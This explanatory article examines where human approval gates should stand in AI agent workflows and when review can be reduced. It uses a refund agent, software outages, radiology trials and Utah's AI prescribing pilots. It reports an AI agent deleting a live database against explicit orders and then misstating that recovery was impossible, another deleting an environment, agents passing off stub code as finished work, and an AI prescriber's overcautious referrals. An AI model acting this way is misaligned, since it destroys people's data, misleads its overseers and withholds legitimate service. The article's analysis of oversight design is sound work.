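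Lamb now uses some of the time he saves to ask for changes. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it, and its effect became much easier to see. He couldn't give every submission that much attention.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, though they haven't tested either idea. The retailer would have to choose the length of the run carefully, because a good reviewer who stops 2.4 percent of refunds, mostly as false alarms, will approve 100 in a row about one time in twelve.

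### Planting known errors

By planting errors in the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, the retailer would also learn where to limit reviewers' workload. Turan's simulation, in which escalating everything backfired, used an assumed rate of reviewer fatigue, but the retailer could measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

Suppose two reviewers share the 200 refunds, 100 each. Every day the software adds two false claims to each reviewer's queue, one among the first 20 cases and one among the last 20, and cancels the payment whatever the reviewer decides. After 50 working days, one reviewer has caught 46 of the 50 early false claims (92 percent) and 34 of the 50 late ones (68 percent). Her average is 80 percent, the break-even point, but each early review saves the retailer about 24 cents and each late one loses it about 24 cents. The retailer should give her fewer cases or a break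 before the last 20. The test takes five hours of her time, or $150.

A real error reaches her only about once every two days, so the planted ones make errors five times as common. That may keep her more alert, in which case her score will overstate what she would catch if the planting stopped. The planted errors also have to look like real ones, or she will learn to recognise them. Reid and colleagues suggest using past cases as well. Reviewers first work out the right answers with plenty of time, and the organisation then checks how many errors they catch in the same kind of case at their normal pace. The difference shows how many errors they miss because of the workload.

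Planted errors can only resemble mistakes that somebody already knows about. A reviewer might catch every reused photograph in the test and still approve a new kind of forgery, so the retailer also needs its random audit. If a reviewer scores low, the retailer should shorten her queue before reprimanding her. A reviewer who expects punishment for missing a planted claim can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful, and honest customers would wait for their money.

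## At what point in the work should a gate stand?

A gate can fail by coming too early or too late. A reviewer has nothing to check if the agent asks her to approve a $900 refund before it has opened the order. Once the agent has paid the refund, even a rested reviewer with a short queue can't stop it.

### Gates that come too early

Suppose the retailer learns that one model of lamp has a faulty switch. The agent proposes to refund everyone who bought it and expects to pay about 400 customers. An employee approves the plan at nine o'clock. By noon the agent has found that the supplier used the same switch in three other models, and it refunds those buyers too. It pays 6,000 customers $60 each, or $360,000, although the employee approved only about $24,000.

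Her decision was sensible given the facts she had, but the important ones emerged only after she had decided. Refunding the extra customers may even be right, but nobody at the retailer decided to do it.

In Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a software vendor's guide to approval steps, each request specifies the exact action, its target and its expected effect, because a vaguer request can authorise far more than the reviewer intended. For the lamps, the approval might cover one product, at most 450 customers and $27,000 in total. A policy engine whose rules apply across several steps could enforce those limits, and the agent would have to request approval again when it found the other lamps.

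Plan approvals are still useful for choosing a direction, which may be why Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts. But someone who agrees with a plan hasn't checked the steps that follow.

An early gate can also stop an idea before anyone has tested it. Suppose the retailer's staff have ten ideas for improving the agent, such as offering a spare part in place of a refund. Testing each one on stored cases costs $2,000. One of the ten will work and is worth $50,000 a year, but nobody can tell which. A committee that rejects every idea likely to fail will reject all ten. It will be right about nine of them, but the retailer will save $20,000 on tests and miss out on $50,000 in the first year, a net loss of $30,000. A test on stored cases moves no money and reaches no customers, so staff could run it without approval, and the gate could stand just before release.

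Research has the same difficulty, because a question often changes as people work on it. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for mathematical research that reviews the choice of problem and the later proof in different ways. If a proof attempt fails, the system determines whether the fault lies in one derivation, in the structure of the proof or in the statement itself. It tries a related problem only if the statement is at fault. On nine open subproblems, two runs produced results that matched the original question and seven produced narrower or conditional ones. A gate that let through only projects likely to answer the original question in full might have stopped those seven at the start.

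### Gates that come too late

In the blog post *Where to Put the Human*, Pan calls review at the end of an agent's work "mostly theater" because by then the agent has sent its requests, changed the database and scheduled the follow-up. This is true when each step takes effect immediately, but if the agent has only prepared drafts, a review at the end can still stop all of them from taking effect.

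Late gates also let errors spread. Suppose a courier sends all its delivery dates in one file each morning, and one day the agent swaps the day and month in every date. Thousands of decisions then depend on the same mistake. An employee who checked 20 of the agent's dates against the courier's website early that morning would probably notice. If the check came only after refunds were finished, the reviewer would have to catch the wrong date separately in each one.

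Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, tested gates on two scientific workflows in which several results depended on shared steps. They planted faults in 60 test cases and let a control program decide which results to release. With fixed rules but no validation, the program released 37 invalid results. When it validated every result before release, it released no invalid ones and held back only the results that depended on a faulty step. Adding a language model to choose corrections and review the releases made no measurable difference. The faults were artificial, so real work would probably not reach zero, but the experiment supports checking results before anyone uses them.

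Work also becomes harder to reject as more of it is completed. Suppose three engineers and their agents spend three weeks rebuilding the retailer's returns page. On the Friday before launch, a reviewer finds that they worked from last year's returns policy. The three weeks already spent shouldn't affect her decision, but the time needed to redo the work should, and the retailer may have announced the launch. She will be tempted to approve the page and ask for corrections later. A ten-minute check of the policy on the first day would have caught the mistake. She would be less tempted to approve the page if an agent could redo the job overnight for a few dollars.

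### Five steps and one gate

Some refunds take more work than a broken lamp. Suppose a customer paid for several items partly with a voucher, and two of them arrived damaged. The agent reads the message, matches the photographs to items on the order, applies the returns policy, calculates the amount and prepares the payment. If each step is 98 percent reliable and no step corrects an earlier mistake, the chance that all five are right is

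0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904.

About one refund in ten is therefore wrong, although each step looks nearly perfect.

The best place for a single gate depends on where the errors start. The table compares two cases for 1,000 such refunds. In the first, every step is 98 percent reliable. In the second, matching photographs to items is only 92 percent reliable and the other four steps are 99.5 percent reliable, so the overall reliability is about the same. The gate after matching checks only that step, and reviewers correct every error they catch.

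| | Wrong refunds if errors are spread evenly | Wrong refunds if most errors come from matching |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 96 | 98 |
| Gate at the end that catches 80% | 19 | 20 |
| Gate at the end that catches 60% | 38 | 39 |
| Gate after matching that catches 80% | 81 | 36 |

If errors are spread evenly, the end is clearly the better place, because a gate after one step misses everything that goes wrong in the other four. If most errors come from matching, a reviewer at the end has to catch at least 64 percent of all errors to do as well as the gate after matching. That may be hard, because she sees a tidy calculation based on the wrong item, while a reviewer straight after matching only has to compare a photograph with a product.

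The earlier gate also saves work. Matching goes wrong in about 80 of the 1,000 refunds, and either gate catches 64 of those at an 80 percent catch rate. A reviewer at the end sends the agent back to redo four steps in each, or 256 in all, while a reviewer after matching sends it back to redo one step in each, or 64 in all. The difference may come to a few dollars for an AI agent, but it could be most of the budget on a building site or in a laboratory.

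Using both gates at 80 percent would leave about seven wrong refunds if the two reviewers' misses were independent. The retailer can find out where errors start by tracing each one in its audit sample back to the first wrong step. Without that information, a single gate should go at the end of the work, but before the payment.

### Just before the point of no return

The main recommendation is to let the agent do all the reversible work and stop it just before the first step that can't be undone. In Pan's refund example, the agent looks up the customer, verifies the order and calculates the amount by itself, and a person approves before it issues the refund. Elastic likewise puts the pause immediately before the first step that increases the impact. An earlier pause would delay searches that change nothing, while a reviewer at a later one could only confirm what the software had already done.

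For the $900 television, the agent reads the message, finds the order, examines the photographs and works out the amount. It then drafts a payment instruction and a reply to the customer, but it has no access to the tools that send them. If the retailer drops the case at this point, it loses only a few cents of computing. The reviewer sees the amount, the card, the order record, the photographs and the reply on one screen. If she approves, ordinary software makes the payment, waits for the bank to confirm it and then sends the reply. If she declines, the retailer has told the customer nothing that it must take back.

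Pan would let the confirmation email go out automatically after the approval, since the important decision has been made by then. That works for a standard message. But if the agent writes the email itself, it could promise a free replacement as well as the refund, so the reviewer should approve the text too.

Some jobs include several steps that can't be undone. An agent might order a replacement from a supplier, cancel a delivery and tell the customer. The retailer can often move such steps to the end, as Microsoft advises, and put them behind one gate. That doesn't work if the agent needs an answer from the supplier before it can continue. Each message to the supplier then needs its own check, or a rule narrow enough to make the message safe without one.

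The retailer can also delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible, for example by holding a payment for two hours or moving deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. A check during that time can still stop the payment or recover the files.

### If the facts change after approval

A reviewer approves a case based on what she has seen, but the case can change before the payment goes out. Suppose she approves the television refund at 10:00. At 10:20 the warehouse opens the returned box and finds a much older television of a different make. At 10:30 the payment software reaches the case in its queue and sends $900. The proven limit on refunds doesn't stop the payment, because $900 is no more than the customer paid.

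The remedy is to make the approval valid only for the facts the reviewer saw. When the reviewer approves, the software stores the order number, the amount, the card and a version number that goes up whenever someone updates the case. Just before paying, the software compares the stored version with the current one. If they differ, it doesn't pay and returns the case to the reviewer with the change highlighted. The software also has to lock the case while it compares the versions and pays, so that nobody can update it before the payment goes through.

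Only changes that could affect the decision should raise the version number. If correcting a street name sends the case back, the reviewer will soon learn to approve returned cases without reading them. Each approval should also trigger only one payment. If the software retries after a failed connection to the bank, it should use the same payment reference so that the bank can recognise the repeat.

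Approvals also need an expiry time. Elastic's pause step waits indefinitely unless an engineer sets a limit, and its example limits the whole workflow to 30 minutes. That suits a failing server, where the evidence soon goes out of date. A refund approval could reasonably last until the end of the day, as long as the version check still applies. Elastic also warns that paused requests can build up unnoticed, so reviewers need a list that shows how long each request has waited. The guide gives no measurements of how many mistakes this design stops.

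The control program in Acharya and colleagues' experiment similarly checks, immediately before release, that each result depends on the current versions of its inputs. If contrary evidence turns up after release, the program can only record a retraction, and the researchers still count the result as released.

### What OpenClaw users reported

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts about using it, from January to April 2026. An AI model labelled what each user cared about and whether the user got it. Users got what they cared about in 68 percent of the posts about how well the agent did a task, but in only 29 percent of those about the work of supervising it.

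The researchers also read a sample of posts closely, including 40 from users who wanted to see, approve or answer for what the agent did. In these posts, checks worked well before and after a run but less well during it. One satisfied user had a fixed rule for outreach messages, "nothing sends without a human". Another complained about repeated permission prompts on a Mac Mini for actions the user had just requested. A third ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

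Ma and colleagues distinguish limits people set in advance, records they read afterwards, and requests they must answer while the agent works. Only the requests take up a person's time during the run. Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval remain valid within the scope the user gave it, and that requests arrive through the chat app the user already reads.

The posts come from early adopters and describe convenience rather than errors, so an irritating request may still prevent a disaster. The study doesn't count against a gate just before payment. The rule about outgoing messages also puts a gate just before the action, and the user liked it. People were annoyed when they had to answer the same question twice or couldn't answer at all.

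Checking after the run is also difficult, because a run that did the work can look the same as one that didn't. One user wrote that free models sometimes "quietly ship you a stub and move on", a stub being a placeholder for working code. Ma and colleagues suggest that users write a completion test before the run starts. For the refund agent, the test might be that the bank has confirmed the payment, rather than that the agent has reported making it.

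### Older evidence from software teams

Engineers have long favoured early checks because of a rule of thumb that a software fault costs far more to fix later, often up to 100 times more after delivery. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the general claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to fix problems in later phases. They suggested that the effect might be a relic of older ways of working that still appears in some projects.

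The teams in that study followed an unusually disciplined process with frequent reviews, so other teams may see a steeper rise. The study also measured the effort of fixing a fault, not the harm the fault did before anyone found it. Correcting the code that paid 6,000 customers may take an hour at any point in the project, but the $360,000 will still be gone. The result therefore weakens the case for early gates on work that stays reversible, but not the case for a gate before the payment.

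Late approval by outsiders has a poor record too. DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, reported in 2019 that teams needing approval for changes from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and recommended review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests. These findings came from surveys, and frequent failures may partly explain why some companies required outside approval in the first place. The surveys also predate AI agents, which produce changes much faster than the teams DORA studied.

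### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data while developing the app. When some of its queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to stop making changes, and eleven of those warnings were in capital letters. SaaStr accepts some blame because its staff had not realised that the preview and live versions shared one database.

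The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as initially a test version. Replit's documentation now explains that the editor keeps using the development database after a developer publishes an app, so later work doesn't directly change live data.

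A blocking gate between the agent and the live database would have stopped the deletion, while a review of the finished app would have come too late. Database permissions are the best way to build the gate, because an agent without permission to change live data can't delete that data, whatever the agent concludes from an empty query. Lemkin's warnings came at the right point but were only instructions, which the agent could ignore. A prompt asking him to approve the command might have worked, though people approve many dangerous commands.

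The planning mode is an early gate that helps a user discuss what to build, but it gives no protection once the agent starts work. Better restoration keeps mistakes reversible for longer, provided the user knows about it. A person who believes an agent's claim that the data is gone may not try to restore it. Now that the databases are separate, the riskiest moment is publication, when changes reach real customers, so Replit's users should put their own check there.

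### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV, relaying *Business Insider*'s account of internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant, Q, was one of the causes. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

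The *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this, both in a reply reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) and in its own statement. Amazon says in the statement that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

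The internal documents described something broader. According to NDTV's summary, a 90-day programme covers about 335 critical systems. Two people review each change, engineers document it in an approval tool, and software checks it against central reliability rules. An Amazon vice president called this "controlled friction". Both accounts could be true, because the programme's rules apply to every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI. Roytburg also reports that an early version of a meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting, so the role of AI in the earlier incidents is unclear.

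On 5 March, a change skipped a review gate that Amazon already had, so requiring a second reviewer would have made no difference. The release software should have checked for a matching approval just before each change went live, and refused any change without one.

This was probably the incident with the outdated wiki. If so, the wrong delivery times are harder to prevent, because a senior engineer who trusted the same wiki could have approved the same mistake. A better gate would have come after a small release. Amazon could have sent the change to 1 percent of shoppers and compared the promised delivery times with the old system's before releasing it to everyone. If losses were proportional to the number of shoppers, about 1,200 orders would have been lost instead of 120,000. In its statement, Amazon blamed systems that let one user's error spread further than it should have, which supports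 this kind of limit.

The company had already disputed a similar story about its cloud business, AWS. GeekWire relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself in December 2025. Kiro's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system for 13 hours. Amazon told the newspaper that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that the problem was access, not AI autonomy. The Stack notes that Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems, without specifying who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

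Access review comes early, so a colleague who approves an engineer's access to a live system doesn't know that an agent will later use it to delete that system. A narrower role that excluded deletion would have stopped Amazon's agent, Kiro. Without such a role, Amazon needed a gate that blocked the delete command until a reviewer had checked what the agent was about to remove.

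## When can human review be reduced or removed?

A well-placed human review step can become unnecessary if the AI system improves until it makes few mistakes, or if a program catches more of them than people do. Anthropic made automated approval the default in its coding agent for the second reason. Before an organisation removes its reviewers, it needs to know how often the system is wrong and how many of its mistakes the reviewers have been missing.

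### The rule of three

Suppose a reviewer checks 3,000 of the refund agent's decisions and finds no mistakes. The agent may still make mistakes. An agent that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions will usually get through 3,000 without a mistake, but one that is wrong once in 100 almost never will.

If the error rate is p, each decision has a 1 − p chance of being right, and the chance that n decisions in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, a clean run rules out any error rate that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

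(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1 percent, or ten wrong decisions a day at the retailer's volume. If the reviewer finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if she finds two, it becomes 6.3.

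The rule assumes that she notices every mistake. If she catches only half, an agent that is wrong 0.2 percent of the time looks to her like one that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, so the limit doubles to 6/n. In general,

limit = 3 / (n × catch rate).

At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 3,000 clean reviews would only support an error rate below about 0.7 percent.

A person reviews all of the retailer's 100 daily refunds above $500. Each review costs about $1.60, including the cost of false alarms, and each wrong payment the reviewer stops saves $900 on average. The reviews therefore cover their cost if they stop at least one wrong payment in about 560 refunds. If the reviewer finds no wrong payments in 1,700 refunds, or 17 days' work, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the reviews stop too few to cover their cost.

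The retailer still has to find out why, which it can do by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 90 percent of them, the agent's error rate is below about 0.2 percent and the retailer can consider removing the review. If she catches 10 percent, the error rate could be as high as 1.8 percent, which would cost about $1,600 a day. The review is a waste of money in both cases, but in the second the retailer needs a better check.

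The hard limit on total payments should stay even if the reviewer is removed. To show that a fault occurs less than once in ten million refunds, the retailer would need 30 million refunds without one, which would take more than eight years.

### When the count has to start again

The limit holds only for the same agent handling the same mix of cases. If the supplier updates the model, the 3,000 clean decisions came from a system that the retailer no longer uses. New kinds of fraud also make the record out of date.

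The limit is also much looser for small groups. Only about 30 of the 3,000 clean cases would be in Portuguese, so the error rate in that language could still be nearly 10 percent.

The retailer should also fix the number of cases in advance. If it restarts the count after every error until the agent gets 3,000 decisions right in a row, an agent that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time will pass after about 19,000 decisions on average. Passing is then weak evidence that the agent's error rate is below 0.1 percent.

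### One radiologist instead of two

In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI could select the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

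The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
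| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher with AI. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the upper end was only just inside the margin. The difference, about 82 cancers against 93, could easily be chance. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be chance. In the AI group, fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer were larger tumours (38 against 48).

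Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44 percent reduction in reading. The largest possible reduction is 50 percent if every scan keeps one reader, so the AI removed nearly all the second readings it could.

This is strong evidence that a hospital can drop the second reader for most women, but not that it can drop both readers, because a radiologist still read every scan with the software's help. Good evidence can also take years to produce. The last women joined the trial in December 2022 and the results appeared in January 2026, so a hospital that buys the software today may get a version that the trial didn't test.

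### No radiologist for normal chest X-rays

Some British radiologists are considering letting software report normal chest X-rays with no human reader, while radiologists continue to read the rest (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). UK rules currently forbid this because a person has to sign each report. The idea is attractive because the UK has about 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

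In studies that Nash and colleagues cite, software set up to clear normal X-rays recognised more than 99 percent of abnormal ones. This required cautious settings, so it cleared only 28 to 67 percent of the normal ones. If a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal, and the software recognises exactly 99 percent of those, it wrongly clears 50 abnormal X-rays and correctly clears between 1,400 and 3,350 normal ones. Between 1.5 and 3.4 percent of the X-rays it clears would then be abnormal, which is more than the 1 percent a reader might infer from the 99 percent figure.

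Some of those abnormalities would be harmless. But doctors don't agree on what "normal" means, and the right report depends on the patient's history and symptoms as well as the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal.

Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way of finding errors. Hospitals run discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports for disagreements. If the software is the only reader, there is no other report to compare with its own. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm could replace these audits, because people report few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has called normal.

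If the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year and radiologists re-read 1,000 of them without finding a problem, the error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, by the rule of three. That could still mean up to 60 missed abnormalities a year, or up to 75 if the radiologists notice only 80 percent of what the software misses.

The hospital can mix the sampled X-rays into the ordinary reading list without a label, so that the software's result doesn't influence the people re-reading them. It should do this within days, while a doctor can still call the patient back.

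### Removing review in stages

An organisation can reduce human review gradually through staged removal. People first review every case, then a random sample, and finally only exceptions, which are cases that a rule or the AI system flags. The table shows how the retailer might do this with its 100 large refunds a day. All the checks take place before payment.

| Stage | Refunds the reviewer checks | Reviewing time a day | Condition for moving on |
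|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All 100 | 5 hours | No wrong payment among 1,700 refunds, and at least 80% of planted errors caught |
| Sample | A random 20 | 1 hour | Three months without a return to full review |
| Exceptions | Flagged refunds and a random 5 | 15 minutes, plus the flagged refunds | None |

The first condition is hard to meet. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors, an agent that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, which is half the permitted rate, would still fail it nearly four times in five. The retailer could allow two errors instead, but would then need about 3,500 reviews.

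Before it leaves the first stage, the retailer should write down what will trigger a return to full review. A new version of the model should bring back full review of all large refunds, and a new type of product should bring it back for that product. Three wrong payments in a month's sample of 600 should also trigger it. If the agent's true error rate is 0.1 percent, three errors would turn up by chance in about one month in 56, compared with nine months in ten if the rate rises to 1 percent.

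If the reviewer's score on planted errors falls below 80 percent, the retailer can't rely on her clean reviews since the last good test. It should discard them and find out what is wrong with the review before counting any more.

When a trigger goes off, software should restore full review automatically, and a named manager should have to approve lifting that review. If the restoration isn't automatic, someone has to call a meeting and argue for slower refunds, probably based on three errors that each have an innocent explanation.

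### Utah's AI prescriptions

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, under an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

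The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

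If all of the first 250 cases were clean, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. After 1,250 clean cases, the limit would be 0.24 percent. These limits apply to the whole mix of drugs, and 250 patients is little more than one for each drug on the list. If ten of those patients took blood thinners and all ten cases were clean, the error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 26 percent. The signed agreement requires review of only 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much better test.

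According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases. This figure is generous because it includes cases where one physician approved and the other had doubts. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

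A request for a laboratory result doesn't prove that the renewal was wrong. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

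The system was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians considered 31 percent of its referrals to a doctor unnecessary, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the physicians' reviews from before the change wouldn't show how often the additional approvals are wrong.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. It also sets no condition for returning to full review, although the state can change or end the pilot. Utah did set pass marks for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The table compares these two pilots with a third, in which Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy guidance describes Legion's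 terms, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's.

| | Physician approves first | Physician checks every case afterwards | Later checks | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
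| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample each week | None |

Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 percent would both be too low to pass Legion's first test, if the two companies count agreement in the same way. But Legion's pass marks aren't very strict. Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 percent.

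In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was worried about what would happen when those reviews ended.

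Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. By then Utah had taken several drugs off the list for safety reasons, including one for irregular heartbeats. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the pilot began. The first phase collects such data while physicians can still stop a mistake, so his objection would be stronger if the state let Doctronic move to the next phase without meeting a set standard. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

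### Why a gate may never come back

A plan to restore review depends on people who can still do it. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal X-rays will become less sure of what a normal one looks like, and that trainees will never learn. The X-rays left for radiologists would also be harder on average, which could tire them and lead to more mistakes. These concerns are plausible but not based on measurements. Mixing some normal X-rays back into the radiologists' lists would help with both problems, and the same X-rays could serve as the audit.

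Reducing review also reduces the evidence of errors. If the retailer's agent starts getting 1 percent of large refunds wrong, checking a random 20 a day will find about five errors a month. Checking five a day will find between one and two, so the three errors that trigger a return to fuller review would take more than two months to appear. Meanwhile, a manager may notice that the audit rarely finds anything and propose cutting it further. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer campaign group, makes a similar complaint about pilots like Utah's, where human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

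Cost adds to the pressure to leave human review off. Once the retailer has moved its reviewer to another job, restoring review means finding someone to do five hours of work a day and making customers wait. The retailer sees the savings from leaving it off in its accounts every month but may never discover the wrong payments.

Approving one use of AI can also make the next use easier to approve. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls this "scope creep". According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warned that companies may significantly change a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. Utah began with prescription renewals in January and had approved an AI system for first prescriptions by the autumn, with fewer patients in the stage where a physician approves everything. Acne creams are less dangerous than blood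 thinners, so a smaller test may be reasonable. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that the government is paying to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. Once radiologists across England work with these tools, letting the software report some X-rays alone may look like a small change.

People who want to keep human review can have their own interests in doing so. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI in medicine, told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Keeping review also harms patients who wait a month for an X-ray report or run out of medicine.

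The retailer could schedule a week of full review every quarter so that returning to it becomes routine. At 100 refunds a day, each week would take 35 hours and cost about $1,050 in reviewers' time. The reviewers would stay in practice, and the retailer would get 700 fully checked refunds and find out whether it still has enough people to review every refund.

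## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

An organisation can't always remove its reviewers just because its AI has a good record. Unless the rules change, a UK hospital will need a person to sign each chest X-ray report, however accurate the software becomes. The retailer has more freedom with a $60 refund, because few laws specify who must decide on it. It has less freedom when it hires warehouse staff, and a US health insurer has even less when it refuses to pay for an operation.

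Some laws require that a person be able to oversee an AI system, some require that a person take part in each decision, and some require a named professional's signature. An organisation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a supervisor with a stop button can oversee a hiring system without taking part in any decision about an applicant.

### Being able to oversee a system

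The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review (2026), these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks applicants for jobs in the retailer's warehouse would be.

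Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. A developer might try to meet that duty with an on-screen warning, but there is little evidence that warnings work.

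Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a supervisor who watches decisions as they are made and can intervene may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where the Act requires a blocking gate. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

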